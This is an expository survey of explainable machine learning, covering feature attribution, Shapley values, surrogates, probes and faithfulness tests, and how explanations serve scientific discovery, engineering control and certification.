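# Explainability in science and other high-stakes domains: what explanations must do beyond justifying predictions

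## What it means to explain a model

Explainability is the study of how to tell people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many researchers also call it interpretability. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) repeats an earlier list of four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to keep control of a system, to improve the model, and to discover something new. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

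### From inputs to a prediction

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each input by one weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs the model on past loans with known outcomes, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

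When a model has only three inputs and three weights, anyone can see why an applicant scored badly. A neural network repeats the multiply-and-add step in layers, and large networks have billions of weights. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, applies a non-linear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and outputs the result. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

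Roscher and colleagues point out that a network is transparent in the sense that its whole structure can be written down mathematically. But the weights come without meanings. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so no designer decided what a given weight was for. Examining neurons one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Watching the outputs is not enough either, because two models can give the same answers on every test while one relies on sound evidence and the other on a shortcut that will fail later.

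Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler approximation that people can understand. Any such approximation omits something, and kinds of explanation differ largely in what they omit.

### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanations in use are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model is trained. The most common is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a given output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare those scores with what she knows of the disease.

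A selected rationale drops the scores and keeps only the part of the input that mattered, which for text is usually a set of highlighted words. In an example from Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a model checks a claim against a passage of evidence, and the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Separate words cannot show that the model matched the "Rodney" in the claim to the "Rodney" in the evidence, so some methods select pairs of words or longer spans.

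*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would flip the prediction. For example, a refused borrower might be told that the model would have approved the loan if their yearly income had been $4,000 higher.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, such as a short list of weighted words that reproduces a spam filter's behaviour on emails similar to one it blocked. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, the best-known method for building surrogates. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting words at random, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The aim is to find the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures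 how badly g mimics the original model f, π defines which copies count as close, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g serve as feature attributions, so surrogates and feature attributions overlap as kinds of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case.

A developer can also avoid the problem by building a model that is interpretable by construction, such as a credit scorecard that adds 20 points for five years in the same job and subtracts 30 for a missed payment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs to be checked. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers treated those weights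 as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

The remaining kind concerns activity inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to extract a piece of information from a larger model's activations. If a probe can recover each word's part of speech from a middle layer of a language model, then that layer carries the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can erase the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. An elaborate probe may also compute the property itself from signals that the larger model never combines.

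Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to approximate the activations h as a combination of many features, h ≈ Dz, where D is a learned dictionary of directions and z lists how strongly each one is present. Its training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z, which leaves only a few features active for any one input. In a language model, one feature might be active wherever a text mentions the colour blue, even if no single neuron behaves that way. The features have no labels, so a person or another model has to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues report that many features may have no causal effect on the model's output.

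### Sharing credit between two inputs

Feature attribution is harder when two inputs work together. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean payment record, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). The model is then f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a steady income, x₂ is 1 for a clean record, and each is 0 otherwise. When an applicant has both, it is not obvious how much of the approval is due to the income.

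The usual answer comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and Lundberg and Lee showed that several existing attribution methods were versions or approximations of it. Their method, SHAP, is now among the most widely used. The calculation compares the explained case with a reference input, here an applicant with neither advantage, (0, 0), whom the model refuses. It switches the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their actual values and credits each with the resulting change in output.

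| Order of switching | Credit to income | Credit to payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then record | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
| Record first, then income | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever input comes second collects all the credit. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the Shapley value averages them. For d inputs the formula is

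φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all d! orders, P is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(P) is the model's output when only the inputs in P are present. The credits always add up to the difference between the explained output and the reference output. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is generally out of reach above about 20 inputs, and software therefore samples or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

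If the reference input is instead (1, 0), an applicant with a steady income and a bad record, the income no longer changes, so its attribution is 0 in either order and the payment record's is 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to make the point that both results are correct, each for its own comparison. The applicant could therefore receive one explanation that attributes half of the decision to income and another that attributes none, for the same model and the same approval. An attribution is close to meaningless unless its reference input is stated.

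### Reliability, faithfulness and plausibility

Reliability is how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, whether or not the model is right. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. These are easy to confuse, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often do.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a classifier can be accurate while relying on irrelevant words. They trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into two topics, Christianity and atheism. It got 94% right on messages held back from training. When they applied LIME to one of its predictions, the words with the most influence included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99%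 of those were in the atheism group.

As far as anyone can tell, that explanation was faithful, because the classifier did rely on those words. It was also implausible, because the words have no apparent connection to atheism. The classifier scored well because the held-back messages contained the same accidental clues as the training messages, but it was unreliable because other writing about religion would not contain them. If the method had highlighted "God" and "church" instead, readers would have found the explanation convincing and would probably have missed the fault.

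Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Evidence that an explanation helps people therefore cannot replace a direct test of faithfulness, such as deleting the supposedly important inputs to see whether the output changes.

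### What makes a domain high-stakes

One reason to call a domain high-stakes is that errors there do serious harm or are hard to undo. Ribeiro and colleagues name medical diagnosis and terrorism detection as areas where acting on a prediction with blind faith could be catastrophic. A film recommender that gives the wrong reason for a suggestion, by contrast, does little harm.

Some decisions are high-stakes even when the model is right, because the person affected is entitled to know the reasons. Roscher and colleagues mention loan applications, hiring and insurance. A bank that correctly refuses a risky borrower but gives a false reason still wrongs that borrower, who may spend a year trying to fix the wrong problem.

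Science is also a high-stakes domain, though the harm is slower. When a laboratory reports that a model has identified the genes behind a disease, other groups plan experiments around the finding, and a mistake can waste years of work before anyone traces it. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are enthusiastic about learning science from trained models, but warn that after-the-fact justifications, especially ones that mimic human reasoning, can create a false sense of understanding.

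### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A borrower who is refused a loan wants to understand the lender's model because it made the decision, whereas a biologist usually has no interest in a model for its own sake. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take up the philosopher Emily Sullivan's distinction between understanding *of* a model and understanding *with* it. The hope behind understanding with a model rests on an argument in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that an AI system that outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows.

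The two aims can call for different calculations. The Shapley formula requires the model's output when some inputs are absent, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill the gaps. The interventional version draws values without regard to the inputs that are present, while the observational version draws values that tend to accompany them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the observational version gave it some of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. That credit is wrong as an account of the model, but a researcher interested in mortality might want to know about the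 correlation.

They then tried both versions on one task of each sort. For lending, they trained a model on real loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top ten features to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, which gives credit only to features that the model uses. For biology, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. This type of model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, so a strictly faithful explanation of it omitted genes that affected the response.

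The biological result depends on the simulation. Chen and colleagues knew which genes were causal because they had chosen them and defined the response as a simple sum of them. A biologist studying a real drug has no list of causal genes to check against. Spreading credit across correlated genes will also raise the rank of some genes that are only correlated with the causal ones, and distinguishing them requires an experiment on the genes themselves.

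## Why science asks for more than accurate predictions

People who ask why a model produced an output usually have one of five goals.

| Goal | Who asks | What they ask | What the answer lets them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying an output | A refused borrower or a patient | Why did I get this result? | Contest the decision, or change what led to it |
| Catching errors | A developer or a clinician | Does the model rely on something irrelevant? | Overrule the output, or repair the model |
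| Guiding a design | An engineer | Which parts of the system drive the result? | Choose what to change |
| Certifying a system | A regulator or an insurer | How will it behave in conditions nobody has tried? | Approve or restrict it, and assign liability after a failure |
| Discovering something new | A scientist | What in nature makes the prediction come true? | Form a hypothesis and test it |

A prediction alone seldom lets anyone do these things. If a model predicts that a wing will crack under a certain load, an engineer knows to reject that wing. If she also learns that the stress is concentrated at one joint, she can reinforce the joint and keep the rest of the design.

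### Discovery, optimization and certification

Vinuesa and colleagues divide the scientific and technical uses of explainability into discovery (science), optimization (engineering) and certification (auditing). For discovery, they want the simplest causal account the data allow, and they would give up some accuracy to get it. For optimization, the explanation has to identify something an engineer can change.

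Vinuesa and colleagues begin their case for explanation in certification with aviation. Engineers test each component of an aircraft on the ground, then fly it, and after a crash investigators can usually trace the failure to its cause. A neural network's failures can't be traced this way. The researchers suggest that auditors check a model's explanations against known physics, watch how the explanations change in unfamiliar conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. This proposal is a sketch, with no worked example of a system that passed such an audit. Their optimization example, by contrast, is an experiment with measured results.

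### An experiment on turbulent drag

When a fluid flows quickly past a wall, the turbulence near the wall sustains itself. Vortices produce long streaks of slow and fast fluid, and the streaks become unstable and break up, which creates new vortices. This process increases friction. Engineers can interfere with it by blowing and sucking small amounts of fluid through the wall, but they have to decide where and when.

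Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025), in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, simulated a channel with such a wall and trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Each controller received the fluid's velocity at a single point above it. One version was rewarded for reducing friction directly. Two others were rewarded for weakening structures that specialists have long considered important: the streaks, and the bursts that lift slow fluid off the wall or push fast fluid towards it.

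The reward for the remaining version came from an explanation and did not include friction. The team first trained a network to predict the whole velocity field a moment later, with an error of about 1%. They then used SHAP to score every point in the flow by its effect on the accuracy of that prediction, with the average flow as the reference input. Finally, they trained a second network to estimate the scores quickly, because exact scores would have taken too long to compute at each step. The controller had to shrink the scores, and so calm the regions that mattered most to what the flow did next.

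The team tested the controllers on a larger channel from 150 starting conditions and compared them with opposition control, an older fixed rule that blows or sucks against the vertical motion above the wall. The net saving is what remains after subtracting the power the control uses.

| What the controller tried to reduce | Drag reduction | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 33.7% | 30.6% |
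| Friction | 31.9% | 25.9% |
| Bursts | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| Streaks | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Vertical motion (opposition control) | 22.9% | 22.7% |

The SHAP controller also did best in two flows it was not trained on. In a faster channel flow, it beat the friction controller by only about one percentage point. In a flow that thickens as it moves along a flat plate, it cut drag by 32%, compared with roughly 8% for the friction controller and 15% for opposition control.

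Vinuesa and colleagues conclude that the explanation led the controller to the cause of the drag rather than a symptom. They may be right, but Beneitez and colleagues also offer a more mundane interpretation. Each controller receives very little information about the flow, and the SHAP reward may be an easier signal to learn from. The same team reproduced the effect in a toy problem with no turbulence and no mechanism to discover. A program searching a bumpy landscape for high ground did better on average with a SHAP reward than with the height itself. The figures for each reward come from the best controller in several training runs, so the 1.8-point gap in the main test might shrink or grow with retraining. The 24-point gap on the flat plate is much harder to attribute to chance.

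The SHAP scores in that experiment explained a prediction of velocity, although the engineer cares about friction. Tonti and Vinuesa (2026), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction*, kept the method and changed the quantity explained. Their best version combined scores for friction and wall pressure. Drag reduction rose only slightly, from 33.2% to 34.4%, but the power needed to run the control fell from 3.0% to 0.4% of the original friction loss, which brought the net saving to 34.0%. The new controller acted mostly where the wall pressure was close to zero and blowing takes little power, even though its reward did not include the power used for pumping. They have shown this only in simulation and at one flow speed so far, but it suggests that designers should choose the quantity to explain as carefully as the explanation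 method.

### What philosophers have required of an explanation

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature together with the facts of the case. A standard counterexample involves a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length

s = h / tan θ.

When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and these facts seem to explain it. We can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle just as rigorously (h = s tan θ), but this second deduction doesn't explain the height. The pole is 10 metres tall because somebody built it that way, not because of its shadow.

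A network trained to estimate the heights of poles from photographs of their shadows could be extremely accurate, and it would be no help to someone who wanted a taller pole. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states the general point about scientific prediction models as an inequality:

p(y | x) ≠ P(y | do(x)).

The left side is the model's probability for y when someone observes x, while the right side is the probability of y in the world when someone sets x to that value. Lengthening the shadow with a lamp changes x but not the pole.

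Later philosophers proposed what an explanation needs beyond deduction. Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event requires tracing its causes, and James Woodward held that it requires showing how the outcome would change if we intervened. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who had biology in mind, argued that an explanation should describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they interact to produce the phenomenon. For example, a biologist explains the circulation of blood by describing how the heart's chambers contract and its valves close.

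Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher emphasised unification instead. On their view, Newton's theory of gravity explains so much because one pattern of reasoning covers falling apples, tides and planets. Kitcher could say why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height without mentioning causes. Poles still have heights at night, when they cast no shadows, so scientists need another way to derive heights, for example from how people made the poles. That makes the derivation from shadows redundant.

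Philosophers have not settled which account of explanation is right, and the accounts conflict in many cases. Scientists can still use them to work out what to ask about a trained model, and they can't answer any of those questions by pointing to a high score on held-out data.

### What discovery needs

Suppose a search program found the best battery material ever known, and companies could manufacture it the next year. Mario Krenn and colleagues use this case in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) to distinguish discovery from understanding. Chemists would understand the material only if they could apply the principle behind it in other situations without running the full computation again. By that standard, they classed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as an oracle, which supplies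 predictions without this understanding. Scientists need some of this understanding to build on a finding.

One reason is that a model's accuracy under one set of conditions doesn't show whether it will work under others. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a network that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of about 10%, and was developed using 2,000 simulated universes and around a million galaxies. When it was trained on galaxies from one simulation program, it failed on galaxies from another, and the reverse was also true. Because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell whether it had learned some cosmology along with quirks of the software, or only the quirks.

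Scientists also need to know what would happen if they intervened. A gene's activity may predict a disease because the gene helps cause the disease, or because the disease switches the gene on. The gene is equally useful for prediction in both cases, but a drug that blocks it would help only in the first. Vinuesa and colleagues think the central question in all three of their areas is whether a model has captured relationships that stay the same when somebody intervenes.

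Scientists also have to choose their next experiment. A biologist cannot learn from a predicted protein structure which of several hundred amino acids to alter first. Tan and Zhang designed *ExplainableFold* (2023) to narrow the choice. It deletes or substitutes amino acids in AlphaFold's input and searches for a simple set of changes that is enough to keep or alter the predicted shape. A biologist could then make the same changes to a real protein. Until she does, the result only describes how AlphaFold behaves, and how far such results apply in nature is a separate problem.

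### Where the model and the expert disagree

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, describes a procedure for finding new experiments. It starts with a model that predicts at least as well as the best methods built on human knowledge. Researchers use an interpretability method to find the data the model relied on, which Mengaldo calls the machine view, and experts compare it with the data they would have used themselves. Agreement can reassure a doctor who has to act on the result, while a scientist can investigate any disagreement.

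One of Mengaldo's examples is a network that diagnoses heart conditions from electrical recordings. An attribution method marks the stretches of the recording that drove the diagnosis. If cardiologists normally ignore a marked stretch, they have a question they would not otherwise have asked. Mengaldo outlines the same steps for forecasts of extreme weather. He presents both examples as demonstrations of the workflow and does not report a discovery from either.

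Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts, and he assumes that the model has learned something causal about the phenomenon. That assumption is the main difficulty. An expert and a model can disagree because the model has found something new, because it has learned a shortcut, or because the attribution method has misrepresented it. The text classifier that recognised atheism by the word "Posting" disagreed with experts on religion because it had learned a shortcut. The experts were right, and further study of the highlighted words would have taught them nothing new about atheism. Mengaldo acknowledges that the correlations a model learns may be spurious, and that his machine view covers what data a model used but not how the model combined them.

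His demand for understandability also has a drawback. Experts will most easily understand reasons that connect to their existing concepts, and those are probably not the reasons most likely to overturn those concepts.

The turbulence experiment carried out nearly the whole procedure. Specialists had concentrated on streaks and bursts. The SHAP controller reduced drag the most, although it was not especially good at weakening either, so the regions that mattered to the network were evidently not the ones in the textbooks. Beneitez and colleagues could build a controller for each view and compare the results because the flow was simulated, whereas a cardiologist cannot alter a patient's heartbeat to see what happens.

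### When a test can replace the explanation

If a model proposes a new antibiotic and the compound kills the bacteria in a dish, there seems to be little reason to care how the model came up with it. Philosophers traditionally make this point by distinguishing the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. Hans Reichenbach drew the distinction in 1938, and Karl Popper made it famous. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure.

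The philosopher Eamon Duede applies the distinction to deep learning. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025), he holds that AI narrows the range of hypotheses, and that a hypothesis becomes a candidate for belief only after an empirical test. On this view, the model's opacity does no harm because the model is never part of the justification.

Mathematics provides a very clean example because a proof settles whether a claim is true. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. The network did much better than chance, which suggested an unknown connection between the two. Mathematicians guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the result. The network does not appear in the proof. An explanation of its predictions still helped. The team measured which geometric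 properties the predictions depended on, and three stood out. They might have found those three by trying combinations one by one, so the explanation saved labour but added nothing to the proof.

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi turns the distinction into a rule that scientists should use black boxes for discovery but not for justification. He gives two main reasons. First, scientists can't use a method to justify a claim unless they can explain how the method works, and they can't explain how a black box works. Second, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, so the fact that a computer produced it is never a reason to believe it.

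Protein-structure prediction supports Duede up to a point. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes CASP, the blind test that established AlphaFold's reputation. Every two years, teams predict protein structures that have not yet been made public, and the organisers compare the predictions with the real structures. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was far ahead of all earlier systems, although it does not derive its structures from a compact theory of how proteins fold. A biologist who doubts its prediction for a single protein can check it by determining the structure in the laboratory, without needing an explanation of AlphaFold.

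### When the output is the evidence

The public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, too many for anyone to check them all. Researchers use many of them as data. For example, *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical change that cells use to regulate proteins, is associated with regions of a protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold's output indicates which regions those are, and these predictions go straight into the calculation instead of serving as suggestions for a later experiment.

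Mizrahi's rule appears to forbid this, but he would lift the restriction once experiment or observation can verify a system's outputs. CASP arguably provided that verification for AlphaFold 2. Mizrahi's claim that the outputs of a black box cannot be justified is too strong. Doboszewski and Elder point out that scientists can establish trust in an instrument, such as a microscope, without understanding how it works. A record of success under known conditions justifies a system's outputs, though less strongly outside those conditions.

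Rathkopf gives a detailed example of such a justification. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact structure for a protein region that has no fixed shape. Its developers reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by adding training examples in which an earlier model had represented such regions as loose loops. So the system generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalises structures in which atoms overlap and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as shapeless regions tend to be. The system also gives each part of the top-ranked structure a confidence score. The developers checked, on proteins outside the training data, that low scores identify the shapeless regions.

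None of these safeguards explains how the network arrives at a structure. They work because biologists already knew a lot about shapeless regions and could build that knowledge into the checks. Rathkopf accepts that scientists who lack mature knowledge of their subject may therefore be unable to build any reliable procedure around a generative model.

Black hole imaging is a harder case, because astronomers cannot visit a black hole to check the image. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but many different images fit its sparse measurements. An algorithm has to fill the gaps, and astronomers use the resulting image to estimate properties such as the black hole's mass. Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque algorithm for this under three conditions: its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, its users keep track of the biases it may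 introduce, and they have tested it in a domain that other methods have already explored. For use beyond such domains, its results must also agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand an explanation of the algorithm.

Doboszewski and Elder apply the conditions to PRIMO, an algorithm that produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how coarse image features correlate with fine ones, and it uses those correlations to add detail that the telescope could not resolve. No independent method can currently check that detail, so they advise against drawing conclusions from it. PRIMO is not a deep neural network and is relatively transparent. They are concerned instead that the simulations it learned from do not fully match observations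 of the other black hole the telescope has imaged, a mismatch that a better explanation of PRIMO would not fix.

It seems that scientists can often do without an explanation, even when a model's output is the evidence, if they have good independent checks. They need an explanation more when such checks are unavailable, as with the network that failed to transfer between simulated universes. They also need one when even a well-tested prediction does not answer their question.

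Proteins illustrate this second need. Mizrahi cites a 2023 paper by Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, who argue that AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure but not the process of folding. They compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. Even if laboratories confirmed every structure in the database, biologists would not know from that how a chain of amino acids folds into its shape in water. The network may contain part of the answer. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AlphaFold 2 has predicted structural elements absent from the experimentally determined structures, which suggests that it learned some of the dependencies that fix a protein's final shape. But a network could learn those dependencies and still contain no information about the steps by which the protein reaches that shape.

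## How the faithfulness of an explanation is measured

Scientists who need an explanation must first show that it describes the model correctly. They can't look up the true reasons for a large network's output, so they test explanations indirectly. In most tests, they change the model's input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

### Three tests that change the input

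Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known tests of this kind. Let x be the input and s(x) the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the diagnosis it gave. Write φ for the scores in a feature attribution and R for the inputs named by a selected rationale. The tests are

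infidelity(φ) = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

To compute infidelity, a researcher subtracts a random perturbation I from the input. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its input and adding the products gives the change in score that the explanation predicts (φ·I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so zero is a perfect result.

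To measure sufficiency, an evaluator keeps only the inputs named in the explanation and records how far the model's score for its output falls. A small fall means that those inputs are nearly enough to produce the output by themselves. To measure comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes the named inputs and keeps the rest. A large fall is the good result in this test, because it means that the output depended on the removed inputs.

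### A case where the tests disagree

Suppose a model uses two laboratory tests, A and B, and the presence of a fever, C, to estimate the probability of an infection. The estimate starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if A, B or both are positive, and rises by 0.3 if the patient has a fever. For a patient with all three findings, the estimate is 0.9.

| Explanation | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
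|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "C" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency and C by comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. A positive result on A is enough to take the score to 0.6, which C, the fever, can't do alone. But removing A doesn't change the score, because B has the same effect. The two measures also rank longer explanations differently. Naming A and C is better on sufficiency (0 versus 0.3, where lower is better), but naming A and B is better on comprehensiveness (0.5 versus 0.3, where higher is better).

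Infidelity depends on which perturbations the researcher picks. If she removes one finding at a time, the score falls by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0. If the reference input is a patient with none of the findings, the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), and their infidelity is about 0.04. If she removes A and B together instead, the score falls by 0.5. The Shapley values for A and B add up to 0.5, so their infidelity is now 0, while the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) predicts no change and has an infidelity of 0.25.

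Some researchers instead check whether the attributions add up to the difference (here 0.8) between the explained score and the reference score. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method designed to satisfy this condition, such as the Shapley value, passes trivially.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three tests can conflict at once. They construct a model with four inputs and three explanations of one output, each scoring best on a different test. Adding an input never lowers this model's score, so the conflict isn't limited to models that behave strangely.

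### What a test of faithfulness leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues break each test down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

F(e) = 𝒜[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))], with x′ drawn from ν,

where ν is the distribution of altered inputs x′, ℓ grades the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the grades. The explanation itself enters through ν, through ℓ or through both. They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including these six:

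| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs replaced with reference values | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
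| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked inputs altered, a few more at each step | The score falls early | Average over steps |
| Sufficiency | Only named inputs kept | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | The score recovers early | Average over steps |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests define different quantities and would disagree even if researchers computed each one perfectly. They therefore reject the view that the tests disagree because they are imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They also doubt that the designers hold rival theories of faithfulness, since every test on the list evaluates an explanation by how the model's score behaves.

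They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation that names A could mean that the model needed A, which is false for the patient above, or that A alone is enough to produce most of the score, which is true. The explanation makes no definite claim to check until someone decides which meaning is intended.

The choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency depends on how the explanation will be used. A doctor who suspects that the laboratory mixed up sample A needs a test of comprehensiveness, which shows whether the estimate would hold without that sample. If the doctor instead wonders whether a positive result on A is enough to justify treatment, something closer to sufficiency is needed. Shanklin and colleagues would also consider the purpose of the disclosure and any rules about what an institution must disclose. They apply this approach to the notices that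 US lenders send to refused applicants.

The choice of reference input raises the same issue, because two references can give different attribution maps without either being wrong. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With 0°C everywhere as the reference, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880 as the reference, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans.

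Shanklin and colleagues' argument is convincing for the tests it covers, but it covers only feature attributions and selected rationales, for a fixed model whose score has a clear direction. It leaves out the reasoning that language models write down and tests that retrain the model. The framework also admits only tests that use the model through the two scores s(x) and s(x′), so the finding that all the tests share one standard follows partly from this restriction. Some researchers think that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation. That is a rival theory of faithfulness, and the framework excludes their tests.

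### Removing inputs and retraining the model

Much of the other testing concerns images and maps, where every pixel or grid point is an input. Several attribution methods for such models start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies this rate by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions. Its several variants use different rules for this division.

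A researcher who removes a pixel has to replace it with another value, such as black. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats a criticism by Hsieh and colleagues that the choice of value favours explanation methods that use the same value internally. A partly blackened image may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the score can fall for that reason alone.

The problem is worse in Earth science. Higgs and colleagues point out that physical laws link atmospheric variables, so changing one alone usually produces a state that could not occur. They suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together, but do not test the idea.

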